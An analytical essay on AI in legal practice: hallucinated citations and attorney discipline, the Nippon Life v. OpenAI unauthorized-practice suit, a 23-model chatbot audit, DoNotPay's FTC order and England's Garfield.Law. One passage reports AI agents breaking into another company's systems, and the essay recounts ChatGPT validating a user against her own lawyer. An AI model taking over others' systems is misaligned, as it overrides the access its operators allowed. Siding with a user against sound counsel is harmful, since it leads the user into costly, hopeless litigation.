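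The medical duty is more demanding than checking a citation, and much harder to enforce. In a lawsuit, the opponent has a strong incentive to search a brief for mistakes, and anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. Nobody has the same incentive to search a patient's chart, and a board can't easily tell whether a doctor had independent reasons for a treatment. If discipline doesn't reliably prevent invented citations, it will probably be even less effective against careless use of AI in medicine.

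### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting these cases in April 2025. He had found 2,334 worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision in which a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Many entries record a warning and no penalty. The collection doesn't include fake citations that judges missed or ignored.

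Most of the people who filed invented cases had no law license to lose. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted on October 12, 885 (about 59 percent) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (about 39 percent) involved lawyers. One self-represented litigant, Graciela Dela Torre, included an invented citation in her filings against an insurer. Courts can fine such litigants, but New York judges have spared them large fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

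Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000. A lawyer caught by a judge therefore has roughly a one-in-five chance of a professional sanction.

These cases are a tiny share of all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells AI to lawyers, and its comparison favors the technology, because many lawsuits never involve a legal brief and nobody knows how many fakes went unnoticed. But Charlotin has come to a similar view. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

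### Whether discipline deters lawyers

American cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, according to *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026).

| American cases | 2025 | January 1 to July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a fine or other payment | 97 | 58 |
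| With a referral for discipline | 59 | 21 |

The table doesn't support the conclusion of Langham, who writes for Maryland's bar association, that judges have run out of patience. The share of cases that led to a payment fell from 19 to 9 percent, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11 to 3 percent. Courts may not yet have imposed some of the 2026 penalties, since they usually ask for an explanation before punishing anyone, but nothing in the table suggests that they were getting tougher.

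Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a rough test of deterrence, because only lawyers have a license to lose. If the threat of losing it were working well, lawyers' cases should have grown more slowly than those of self-represented litigants. But cases per day roughly doubled in both groups between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026, and lawyers' share stayed close to 40 percent. Lawyers may, however, have taken up AI faster than the public did, in which case discipline could have prevented a larger increase.

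Wider use of AI certainly explains part of the rise. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Better detection probably explains some of it too. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts this because better searching would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument works for decisions that mention a fake citation, but not for fakes that nobody thought to look up in 2023, when few judges and opponents knew that a realistic citation might be invented.

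In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite repeated warnings from judges and extensive news coverage. It has since abated somewhat. Robert gives Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November.

Some of that decline will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. But the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Even if the rest of that month added another hundred, Charlotin found about 150 pre-2026 cases after the year ended. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way, though probably not enough to erase so large a drop in the fourth.

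Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, which fits the timing, because cases fell while more lawyers were using AI. Deterrence could also explain the decline, but its effect should appear first among lawyers, and so far it hasn't. The number of 2026 cases involving American lawyers rose from 256 in Langham's July count to 361 in Vaquill's October count. That increase is about 1.4 cases a day, slightly more than in the first seven months of the year. Late discoveries inflate the figure, so it doesn't show that lawyers were getting worse, but it gives no sign that they improved first.

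The fall may also reflect a change in the kind of mistake. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge can check that a case exists by looking it up, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the point, and judges have little time for that. One federal judge in Texas, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources" for finding erroneous AI citations.

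Discipline may still be useful in ways these counts don't measure. It removes some careless lawyers, and it gives clients and courts someone to hold responsible. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that fining one lawyer makes others check their citations.

### Whether false material spreads

Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, thinks the focus on individual lawyers misses the larger danger. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that professionals copy from each other's work. Lawyers reuse passages from old briefs, and judges take citations from the briefs in front of them. Once a false citation gets through, the next person finds it in a document that a professional has already signed, and has less reason to doubt it. Each reuse makes the citation seem more authoritative even though there is no new evidence for it, and punishing the first lawyer does not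 correct the copies.

Haber also argues that AI errors spread more easily than human ones. Two lawyers who misread a case will usually misread it differently, so their mistakes don't reinforce each other. But a model can give the same invented case to lawyers at different firms, who then appear to have found it independently. Haber's evidence comes from programming, where AI tools sometimes recommend packages (ready-made pieces of code) that don't exist. In a study Haber cites, models consistently repeated 43 percent of the invented names when researchers asked again. The rate for invented legal cases may differ.

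The Georgia case shows the first step of this process. Leslie's false citations moved from her brief into an order signed by a judge, where another lawyer might reasonably have trusted them. The justices discovered them because Payne appealed and somebody looked up the cases, which doesn't happen with most trial court orders.

A librarian at the University of North Carolina tracked the most famous fake decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The judge in *Mata* attached its text to his 2023 ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first included the text with working links to its citations, but within days they replaced it with an image and added disclaimers. Three years later, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a warning about hallucinated cases. As of June 2026, the databases also attach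 notices to hundreds of other decisions that discuss suspect citations, and they try not to link the fakes to anything.

This counts against the strongest version of Haber's claim, since professionals can contain a false case once they know about it. But *Varghese* is the fake that lawyers are least likely to copy by mistake, and Haber is worried about the ones nobody has noticed. Every known example is one that somebody caught, which makes the effect difficult to prove, as Haber concedes in a footnote, and also hard to refute.

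Some of Haber's supporting claims are weaker. Haber relies on a May 2025 news report to claim that hallucinations become more frequent as models improve. Charlotin, however, credits better models with the decline in 2026. Haber also describes all 979 cases then in Charlotin's database as filings by attorneys, though most came from people representing themselves.

Haber proposes intervening at several points, from preventing flawed AI output to correcting decisions that relied on it. Courts already do some of this. Florida's supreme court changed its rules in May 2026 to require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In Georgia, suspending Leslie punished the error, but only vacating the order removed the false citations from the law that others might rely on.

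Researchers could measure how often invented citations end up in court orders by taking a random sample of recent orders and looking up every case they cite. Software can do the lookup quickly. Checking whether each real case supports the point it is cited for would take much longer, because a lawyer would have to read it.

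## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: can a chatbot practice law without a license?

Graciela Dela Torre, the self-represented litigant who cited an invented case against her insurer, Nippon Life, had no law license for a court to suspend. On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI, which made the chatbot she used, in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practicing law without a license. The suit is among the first to accuse a major AI company of this, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

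### The settlement and the filings

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from one side's account, the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), the American subsidiary of a large Japanese insurer.

Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid them until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled on January 2, 2024. In return for a payment, she signed a release giving up every claim connected with the policy. The court then dismissed her case with prejudice, which means she could not bring it again.

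A year later she told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. Probst disagreed, and on January 7, 2025 he reminded her that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The judge denied it on February 13, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The day before the ruling, she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies. She added Nippon to it in March.

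News reports disagree about how much she filed, partly because some count only the first lawsuit. In that case, Nippon counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and one subpoena filed after the motion to reopen. In the second lawsuit, it counts 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One document is included in both of the second lawsuit's figures, so the total for the two lawsuits is 87.

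Any court would have found some of these papers hard to take seriously. The subpoena gave Nippon five days to hand over material including its lawyers' communications, in a case that had been closed for a year. When Nippon's lawyer got extra time to respond after an accident, Dela Torre asked the judge to demand proof of the injuries. One request relied on a decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist at the citation she gave. Nippon later asked ChatGPT about *Carr* and got a summary with the same citation and year. That fits Haber's argument that a model can produce the same fabrication for different people, although Nippon's question supplied the name.

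Nippon says the filings cost it about $300,000. It wants that sum in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. In ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish (2026) reviewed it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

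If Nippon's suit goes further, the full conversation will matter. The complaint paraphrases ChatGPT's replies to Dela Torre without quoting them, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT also warned her that the release would probably defeat her. She had also already told Probst that she wanted to reopen her earlier case when, according to Nippon, she first asked ChatGPT about it.

### Where information becomes advice

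The line between legal information and legal advice is easiest to see by asking the same question twice.

Anyone may give general legal information, such as an explanation of when a settled federal lawsuit can be reopened. Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules lets a judge set aside a final judgment for a short list of reasons, including newly discovered evidence and misconduct by the opposing party. Anyone relying on either of those two reasons has at most a year to ask.

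Now suppose the person adds that they signed a release of all claims, that their own lawyer pressed them to sign a blank signature page, and that they saw the full terms only later. They ask whether they can reopen their case. Answering requires applying the rule to those facts, which is legal advice, and drafting the motion goes further.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT produced roughly these arguments for Dela Torre. One is obviously flawed because it uses the provision on misconduct, which covers only the opposing party, to complain about pressure from her own lawyer. A lawyer would probably have noticed this on reading the rule, but Dela Torre had no particular reason to check.

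The rule also forbids good advice, because telling someone "No, your release covers this claim" applies the law to one person's facts. A chatbot that followed the rule strictly could have explained releases in general and suggested another lawyer, but it could not have told Dela Torre that Probst was right, which is what she most needed to hear.

Conversation also makes it harder to separate general legal information from tailored advice. A book of legal forms gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot that has just read a user's letter may tailor its answer even to a question phrased in general terms. If it gives only general information, the user has to apply it, probably with less skill than the chatbot would.

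Commentators disagree about when ChatGPT's help became the practice of law. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), the technology lawyer Eran Kahana says this happened when ChatGPT told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. But the complaint alleges something slightly different, that ChatGPT called the letter dismissive and manipulative. A friend could say that without practicing law. The draft motion is a much clearer example of legal practice.

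In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) borrows a test from the Minnesota case *Togstad v. Vesely*, under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga thinks a human who did what ChatGPT did would probably have been practicing law without a license. I agree about the result, but the test was designed to decide when a lawyer owes duties to someone, and it depends on whether reliance is reasonable. OpenAI could reply that it is unreasonable to trust a chatbot over one's own lawyer, particularly when the company tells users not to in its terms.

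### How the rules arose

From the Revolution until the middle of the 1800s, many American states let almost anyone practice law. In 1842, New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter, as Kalish recounts.

Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the state's supreme court refused to accept a court paper that an unlicensed agent had signed for one of the parties. It explained that the licensing law protected the party "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The court was concerned about people who appeared before it claiming a skill they didn't have.

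By the end of the century much legal work took place outside court, in contracts, deeds and wills, and corporations had begun to compete for it. Lawyers, who stood to lose business, organized state bar associations and campaigned to stop the corporations. The charge of ignorance was weaker against a corporation than against an individual posing as a lawyer, because a bank could hire people who knew how to draft a will. A better objection was that a corporation's loyalty could be divided. For example, a bank that drafts a customer's will has a reason to name itself as the paid executor.

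Illinois still has a statute from each period. Under the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, "no person" may practice law without a license from the state supreme court. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 forbids corporations to provide legal services to customers. Nippon is suing a corporation over legal services, yet it relies only on the Attorney Act. Nippon mentions in its complaint that OpenAI "is not a professional legal entity", but doesn't connect this to the 1917 Act.

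The omission lets OpenAI argue that a chatbot is not a "person" under the Attorney Act, and that a law written for individuals does not apply to the company behind it. The newer 1917 Act would largely remove that defense, because being a corporation is part of the offense. The judge would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers count as legal services, which is the question most people want the case to settle.

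It also limits what the ruling can settle. If the judge throws out the licensing claim because the Attorney Act covers only people, a future plaintiff could bring a similar claim under the 1917 Act. Nippon might do so itself, since federal judges often let plaintiffs amend their complaints after a dismissal.

A federal district court had already applied these rules to software in 1999, when it found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and other documents, practiced law, as *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* recounts. Texas lawmakers responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. Markovich and Friedman describe a series of such conflicts in *When technology & regulation clash*, from self-help books to LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online.

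### Whether a tool can practice law

OpenAI's main defense to the licensing claim is that ChatGPT is a tool. The company told the court that ChatGPT is not a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal ..." (quoted by RTÉ).

ChatGPT's alleged lack of legal knowledge is a strange defense. Illinois created the rule to protect the public from people who lack legal skill, so a lack of skill cannot excuse someone who breaks it. The defense is also hard to reconcile with the complaint's point that ChatGPT passed the bar exam.

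The personhood argument is better, but it answers a claim Nippon doesn't have to make. The defendants are two OpenAI organizations, not ChatGPT, and the law treats organizations as persons for many purposes. Nippon argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It also cites a definition of legal practice from the Illinois Supreme Court that covers preparing court papers and "all advice to clients". The court wrote it in a 1933 case against a taxpayers' association, so the idea that an organization can practice law is old in Illinois.

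Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because the company praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice while denying that it gives legal advice. I don't think these positions conflict as much as Kalish suggests. A book of legal forms improves access to justice without giving legal advice. But ChatGPT, unlike a form book, can write a motion based on one person's story, and that is a problem for OpenAI. Courts have usually considered what someone did for the client rather than what medium they used. By that standard, ChatGPT's work for Dela Torre looks a lot like the work of unlicensed people whom courts have punished for drafting pleadings.

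OpenAI also says that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT in doing so. She did have a right to represent herself, and self-represented litigants are exempt from the licensing rules, but the exemption doesn't extend to their helpers. Kalish thinks it would be an open-and-shut case if a friend without a license had drafted the same motions.

Other courts have had to decide how to classify chatbots in disputes over confidentiality. On February 10, 2026, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a criminal defendant had created with the consumer version of Claude. Privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and can be disciplined. The same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected material a self-represented plaintiff had prepared with ChatGPT, partly because AI programs are tools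 and not persons. Sharing confidential material with another person can forfeit its protection, so treating a chatbot as a tool may preserve it. OpenAI relies on the same description of ChatGPT in the Chicago case, where it serves the company's own defense, but it can also help users.

Kahana applies the New York ruling to Dela Torre and warns that she may have exposed her legal strategy by uploading it. The warning seems right for the letter from Probst, which she shared without a lawyer's involvement. But the Michigan reasoning appears to cover the drafts she wrote once she was representing herself.

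### Whose intent counts

Nippon's other two claims don't require the judge to decide whether a chatbot can practice law. Nippon is also more likely to recover money on them, because the Attorney Act treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court, which is a wrong against the court and not obviously one against the opposing party.

The first of these claims is interference with a contract. Nippon must show that it had a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it without justification, and that the breach caused a loss. The court has already upheld the settlement, and Nippon almost certainly spent money on lawyers, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI knew of the settlement and intended Dela Torre to break it.

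Nippon says OpenAI knew of the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT, and adds in a later brief that OpenAI monitors conversations. But a company normally knows things through its employees, and the complaint names no employee who read her conversations. If storing a text on a server were enough to count as knowledge, OpenAI would know about every contract its users have uploaded.

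To show intent, Nippon argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking, and that ChatGPT therefore encouraged Dela Torre to break the agreement to hold her attention. This design might explain why ChatGPT took her side against Probst. It would also create a modern form of the divided loyalty that lawyers once objected to in banks. But even if OpenAI wanted to please its users, that doesn't mean it wanted one of them to break a particular contract.

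Nippon also relies on a 2010 appeals court decision about a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users, against the game's rules. Nippon reads it to mean that a programmer can be liable for knowingly supporting software intended for unlawful conduct. The game-playing program had little other use, while ChatGPT has many other uses, such as telling people that their settlement is binding.

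The parties also dispute whether an AI system can have intentions of its own. Nippon cites legal scholars who found that AI agents show behavior that the law usually treats as a sign of intent, such as persistence and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI replies that persistence isn't enough and that the system would have to desire the outcome. Nippon then points to OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" and as "going to extreme lengths", which Nippon contrasts with OpenAI's claim in court that ChatGPT is a program that predicts words.

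Both descriptions can be accurate, since one is about how the software works and the other about how it behaves, but I doubt either settles the case. Agents pursuing a goal over many steps differ greatly from a chatbot answering questions, and even if ChatGPT intended something, the judge would need a reason to attribute that intention to OpenAI. An analysis in the Daily Journal calls Nippon's prospects on this point "dubious" unless the courts find that OpenAI intended people to rely on ChatGPT for legal work.

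The second claim is abuse of process, which means using a court procedure for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Nippon says Dela Torre filed her motions to punish the company, and that OpenAI is jointly liable for helping her. As evidence, the complaint includes pages about her anger at Nippon.

This is hard to reconcile with the interference claim, in which ChatGPT persuaded Dela Torre that she had a case, because here she knew she had none and wanted revenge. The more ChatGPT convinced her, the more likely she sincerely wanted to win, which is a proper reason to file even a hopeless motion. She could have started out sincere and turned vindictive after losing, but then Nippon would have to show that OpenAI knew about the change.

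Nippon's best evidence is the number of filings. It argues that a layperson with painful hands and elbows could not have produced so many without ChatGPT. That is probably true, though it is an odd argument from an insurer that stopped paying her on the ground that she was no longer disabled. But it shows only that ChatGPT made the filings possible, and these two claims require more than that.

OpenAI argues that Dela Torre was responsible for the filings and that the judge in her cases was there to deal with them. Courts do hold self-represented people responsible for what they file. Pierga reports that in January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, wrote that they must "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy, but declined to punish the man in that case. A Missouri appeals court ordered another self-represented litigant to pay $10,000. Neither approach would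 recover much of the $300,000 that Nippon says it spent. If the user alone is responsible, the opponent will usually bear most of the cost.

### A policy for users, or a different product

According to Nippon Life, OpenAI changed its usage policies on October 29, 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon treats the earlier lack of a ban as evidence that OpenAI tolerated such use. By October, however, Dela Torre had been filing for nine months.

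The policy restricts users but doesn't by itself change what the software does. People who ask ChatGPT about a lease can break the rule without having read it and still get an answer. The policy's main practical effect may be to help OpenAI in court, where the company can say that users accepted the terms.

Kahana considers this kind of disclaimer useless and argues that the case would fit better under product liability law. Under that law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable harm. The court would therefore examine what OpenAI allowed its system to say to anyone, rather than what it said in one conversation. Kahana's alternative system would refuse to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, state which facts about the court and jurisdiction it lacked, and keep records for later review. An outside body would certify it before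 release.

This would avoid the argument about whether software is a person, and it would give developers something definite to build. But product liability generally compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and Nippon lost only money. A built-in refusal would also block good advice along with bad. Kahana's ideal system could not have told Dela Torre that her release was binding. Such a system would probably leave people better off if they consulted a lawyer after a refusal, but it might not if they guessed.

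### An audit of 23 chatbots

Nippon's case concerns one user. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, published in November 2026 by Escher, Elliott and colleagues at Berkeley and Swarthmore, examines how often chatbots do what the law reserves for lawyers.

The researchers started from 65 cases in which courts had ruled on the unauthorized practice of law by unlicensed people or companies. The cases came from 33 state and federal courts and concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. In one, a company drafted a court paper for an Ohio couple facing foreclosure and told them to file it themselves. The researchers rewrote each case as a first-person story, changing names and details so that models couldn't just recall the decision. They followed each story with three requests. For the Ohio couple, these were to identify which documents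 to file, help write them, and list which legal authorities to cite.

They gave each request to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, three times with the user's state included and three times without, which produced 26,910 responses. Another AI model then assessed whether each response amounted to practicing law, using scoring rules based on the judges' reasoning in that case.

| Result | Share of responses |
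|---|---|
| Gave legal advice, all models | 58.4% |
| Gave legal advice, lowest model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 20.3% |
| Gave legal advice, highest model (DeepSeek R1) | 88.5% |
| Gave legal advice, average of OpenAI's three models | 76.1% |
| Mentioned a lawyer, legal aid or another outside source | 81.0% |
| Clearly recommended one | 61.5% |

In the audit, newer models gave advice more often. Most models were also more likely to give advice when the user named a state, by about 4 percentage points at the median. Models recommended outside help, such as a lawyer, less often after the first request in a conversation. Newer models also recommended it less often than older ones, but that trend could be chance (*p* = 0.077).

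Two of the three OpenAI models came out after the company's October 2025 policy. One of them, released almost a year later, referred users elsewhere in 38.8 percent of its responses, the lowest rate among all 23 models. The researchers used the developer interface, so ChatGPT itself may behave somewhat differently. Even so, there is no sign that the policy, a rule for users, made OpenAI's models more reluctant to give advice.

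Anthropic has changed its published principles for Claude. In 2023 it instructed the model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. The 2026 version compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave legal advice about 36 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. The change probably contributed to this difference, but the models also differ in other ways, since Haiku is the default for free users and Fable was the top paid model.

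The overall rate of 58.4 percent depends on a strict standard, which counted a response if any part of it amounted to practicing law, whatever disclaimers it carried. In the Ohio example, offering a template or citing a single authority in support of the couple's case was enough. Judges have treated human helpers the same way, although a court might treat software differently. The AI judge agreed only moderately well with the human experts, who agreed more with each other. The figures are good enough to show that such responses are common, but small differences between models mean little.

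Four lawyers each read ten conversations in their own field and found many problems with the advice. The chatbots rarely asked for the facts that a lawyer would want first, much as history-taking was missing in the Oxford trial. In car accident cases, for instance, some never asked about neurological injuries, which clients often don't mention because they focus on broken bones. When asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested bankruptcy without finding out whether the owner could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it.

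Other failures involved the chatbots' questions and advice. One asked an immigrant about arrests and overstayed visas, though lawyer-client confidentiality would not have protected anything the user typed. Another recommended threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state regulator, which the reviewing lawyer thought might count as extortion.

These reviews are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them. Forty conversations is a small sample, the lawyers knew they were reading a chatbot's work, and they had no advice from human nonlawyers or from busy lawyers to compare it with. The lawyers praised some things, such as the lists of resources.

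### Whom the rules protect

Since *Robb v. Smith*, judges have justified these rules as a protection for clients. Deborah Rhode and Lucy Buford Ricca's *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014) examined how states enforce them. As *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* summarizes it, the study found that lawyers filed complaints more often than consumers did, and that most enforcement officials reported few cases of serious consumer harm in a given year. Leland's theory would predict something similar.

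One reply is that harmed clients often stay silent. An immigrant who misses a deadline by following an unlicensed adviser's instructions may be deported before anyone can take a complaint, and one who is still in the country may be afraid to contact the authorities. Other clients never learn that the advice was bad. Lawyers may complain more often partly because they are hired to repair the damage. On this view, a low number of consumer complaints is weak evidence that there is little harm.

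The 65 cases in the audit support this reply up to a point. They record people who lost homes, immigration status or compensation after relying on someone unqualified. But the researchers deliberately chose areas of law where mistakes are disastrous, so the cases show that serious harm happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Rhode and Ricca's finding is still a reasonable criticism of who does the enforcing, but it is a weaker argument against having any enforcement.

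Their finding also predates chatbots. An unlicensed adviser with an office might serve a few hundred people a year, and officials could reasonably leave most such advisers alone. A chatbot that makes the same mistake in every similar case can affect far more people before anyone notices. It can also help far more people, which is why the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* treats the patchwork of state rules as a barrier to useful software. The ABA Journal opinion piece *The legal profession cannot litigate its way out of technological change* goes further, accusing lawyers of defending their market while most Americans face legal problems alone.

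On the other side, James Mixon, an attorney at the California Court of Appeal, warns in *The practice nobody licensed* (2026) that if a ruling makes nobody responsible, "we might be abolishing our profession". The warning will not reassure anyone who suspects that the rules exist to benefit lawyers. But the concern about responsibility also applies to clients, because someone who loses a home by following a chatbot's advice has no malpractice claim and no disciplinary board to complain to.

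The Berkeley and Swarthmore researchers want bars and courts to either enforce the existing rules against AI companies or set standards that chatbots must meet. But a bar run by lawyers that used the existing rules to shut down a cheap competitor could expect an antitrust suit. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a licensing board controlled by members of the profession can face such suits unless the state actively supervises it. Markovich and Friedman write that this put state bars at risk, and LegalZoom soon used the same theory against the bar in North Carolina.

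Nippon is neither a lawyer defending the market nor a client who was harmed. The licensing rules are supposed to protect Dela Torre, but she isn't a party to the case. The first order Nippon requests would permanently stop OpenAI from helping her. If ChatGPT misled her, she lost her lawyers and perhaps spent a year on a hopeless case, and nothing Nippon has asked for would compensate her.

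## DoNotPay, Garfield.Law and people who cannot afford a lawyer

The kind of order that Nippon Life wants against OpenAI has a precedent in Texas. In January 1999, the federal judge who ruled that the will-making program Quicken Family Lawyer practiced law also banned its sale in the state. The Texas legislature then changed the state's definition of legal practice to exclude books, forms and software that clearly state they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court threw out the ban that summer because the law had changed.

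A disclaimer stops buyers from mistaking a program for a lawyer, but they still don't know whether their will is valid, and Texas didn't require anyone to test the software. The risk was tolerable with fixed forms, because a lawyer could read every form in the program and warn the public about a bad one, but a chatbot writes a new document for each user. The wording of the Texas exemption might be broad enough to cover chatbots too, although legislators in 1999 can't have had them in mind.

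### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay advertised its software as a lawyer, the opposite of what Texas asks. American subscribers paid $36 every two months for what the company called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website compared the product favorably with human lawyers in a quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times*. The quotation came from a high school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

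In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against DoNotPay. *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* describes what happened when someone used the product to sue over an assault. The user entered a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then invited questions and concerns, but it gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings whatever the user typed. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could prove expensive. DoNotPay had claimed that its software would watch for complications such as filing deadlines, but it could not do this without asking when the assault happened.

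According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees hadn't checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had no in-house or outside lawyers to do so. The service connected to ChatGPT, but none of its technology had been trained on a complete, current body of American law. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

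State bars had tried to stop DoNotPay first. In 2023 the company postponed a plan to use its chatbot in court after several bars intervened, according to Engadget's *DoNotPay 'robot lawyer' fined $193K by the FTC*. California's bar had less success with the company's advertising. It began investigating DoNotPay for unauthorized practice in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" claim, but the company kept using it. In June 2023 the bar sent a cease-and-desist notice. DoNotPay replied that it had removed the slogan and the tools for generating legal documents, but the slogan was still in the app stores that November.

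The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* ended the case in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to pay $193,000, about a year's fees from 900 subscribers at $36 every two months, and email everyone who had subscribed from 2021 through 2023. For 20 years, it may not claim that a product performs like a lawyer without evidence from qualified people, using methods the profession accepts. The same applies to any medical, accounting or other professional services it sells.

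The order works much like title protection, since DoNotPay may still write demand letters but may not call the software a lawyer without proof. Ferguson (2024) insisted on that distinction in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He voted for the complaint but pointed out that the FTC doesn't enforce state licensing laws. He doubted that "aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a company built software that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised something less.

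This approach has the advantage of leaving honestly marketed products alone, but it also has a large gap. The FTC's case depended on false or unsupported claims. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not a lawyer, so bad legal advice from ChatGPT would not by itself give the agency the same case.

### How England authorized Garfield.Law

England reserves much less legal work for lawyers than American states do. Anyone may give legal advice there, so a chatbot that explains a lease needs no permission. The law reserves a short list of activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. Garfield.Law helps businesses sue for unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It applied to become a law firm regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which approved it in 2025 after eight months of scrutiny, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises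 first AI-only law firm*.

A user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The letter identifies Garfield as an AI system. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can prepare a court claim, respond to the defense and assemble the trial papers.

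Before approving Garfield.Law, the SRA sought assurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and guard against conflicts of interest. The system takes no step without the client's approval. It also cannot suggest case law, because it might invent cases. This restriction prevents the mistake behind most of the disciplinary cases against lawyers, and it probably does clients little harm, since few small debt claims depend on precedent.

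Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. A client who loses a good claim because Garfield missed a deadline can therefore hold someone responsible and seek compensation backed by that insurance. Dela Torre had neither option when ChatGPT helped with her filings.

It is unclear whether Garfield advises on the merits of a case. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reported that the firm's website said it would not. But Legal Futures reported that the system checks for problems such as an expired time limit and "advises whether they have a claim". A user who is told that the time limit has passed has learned something decisive about the merits. The distinction matters little in England because legal advice is not a reserved activity there,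 but an American regulator copying the arrangement would have to decide what counts as advice on the merits.

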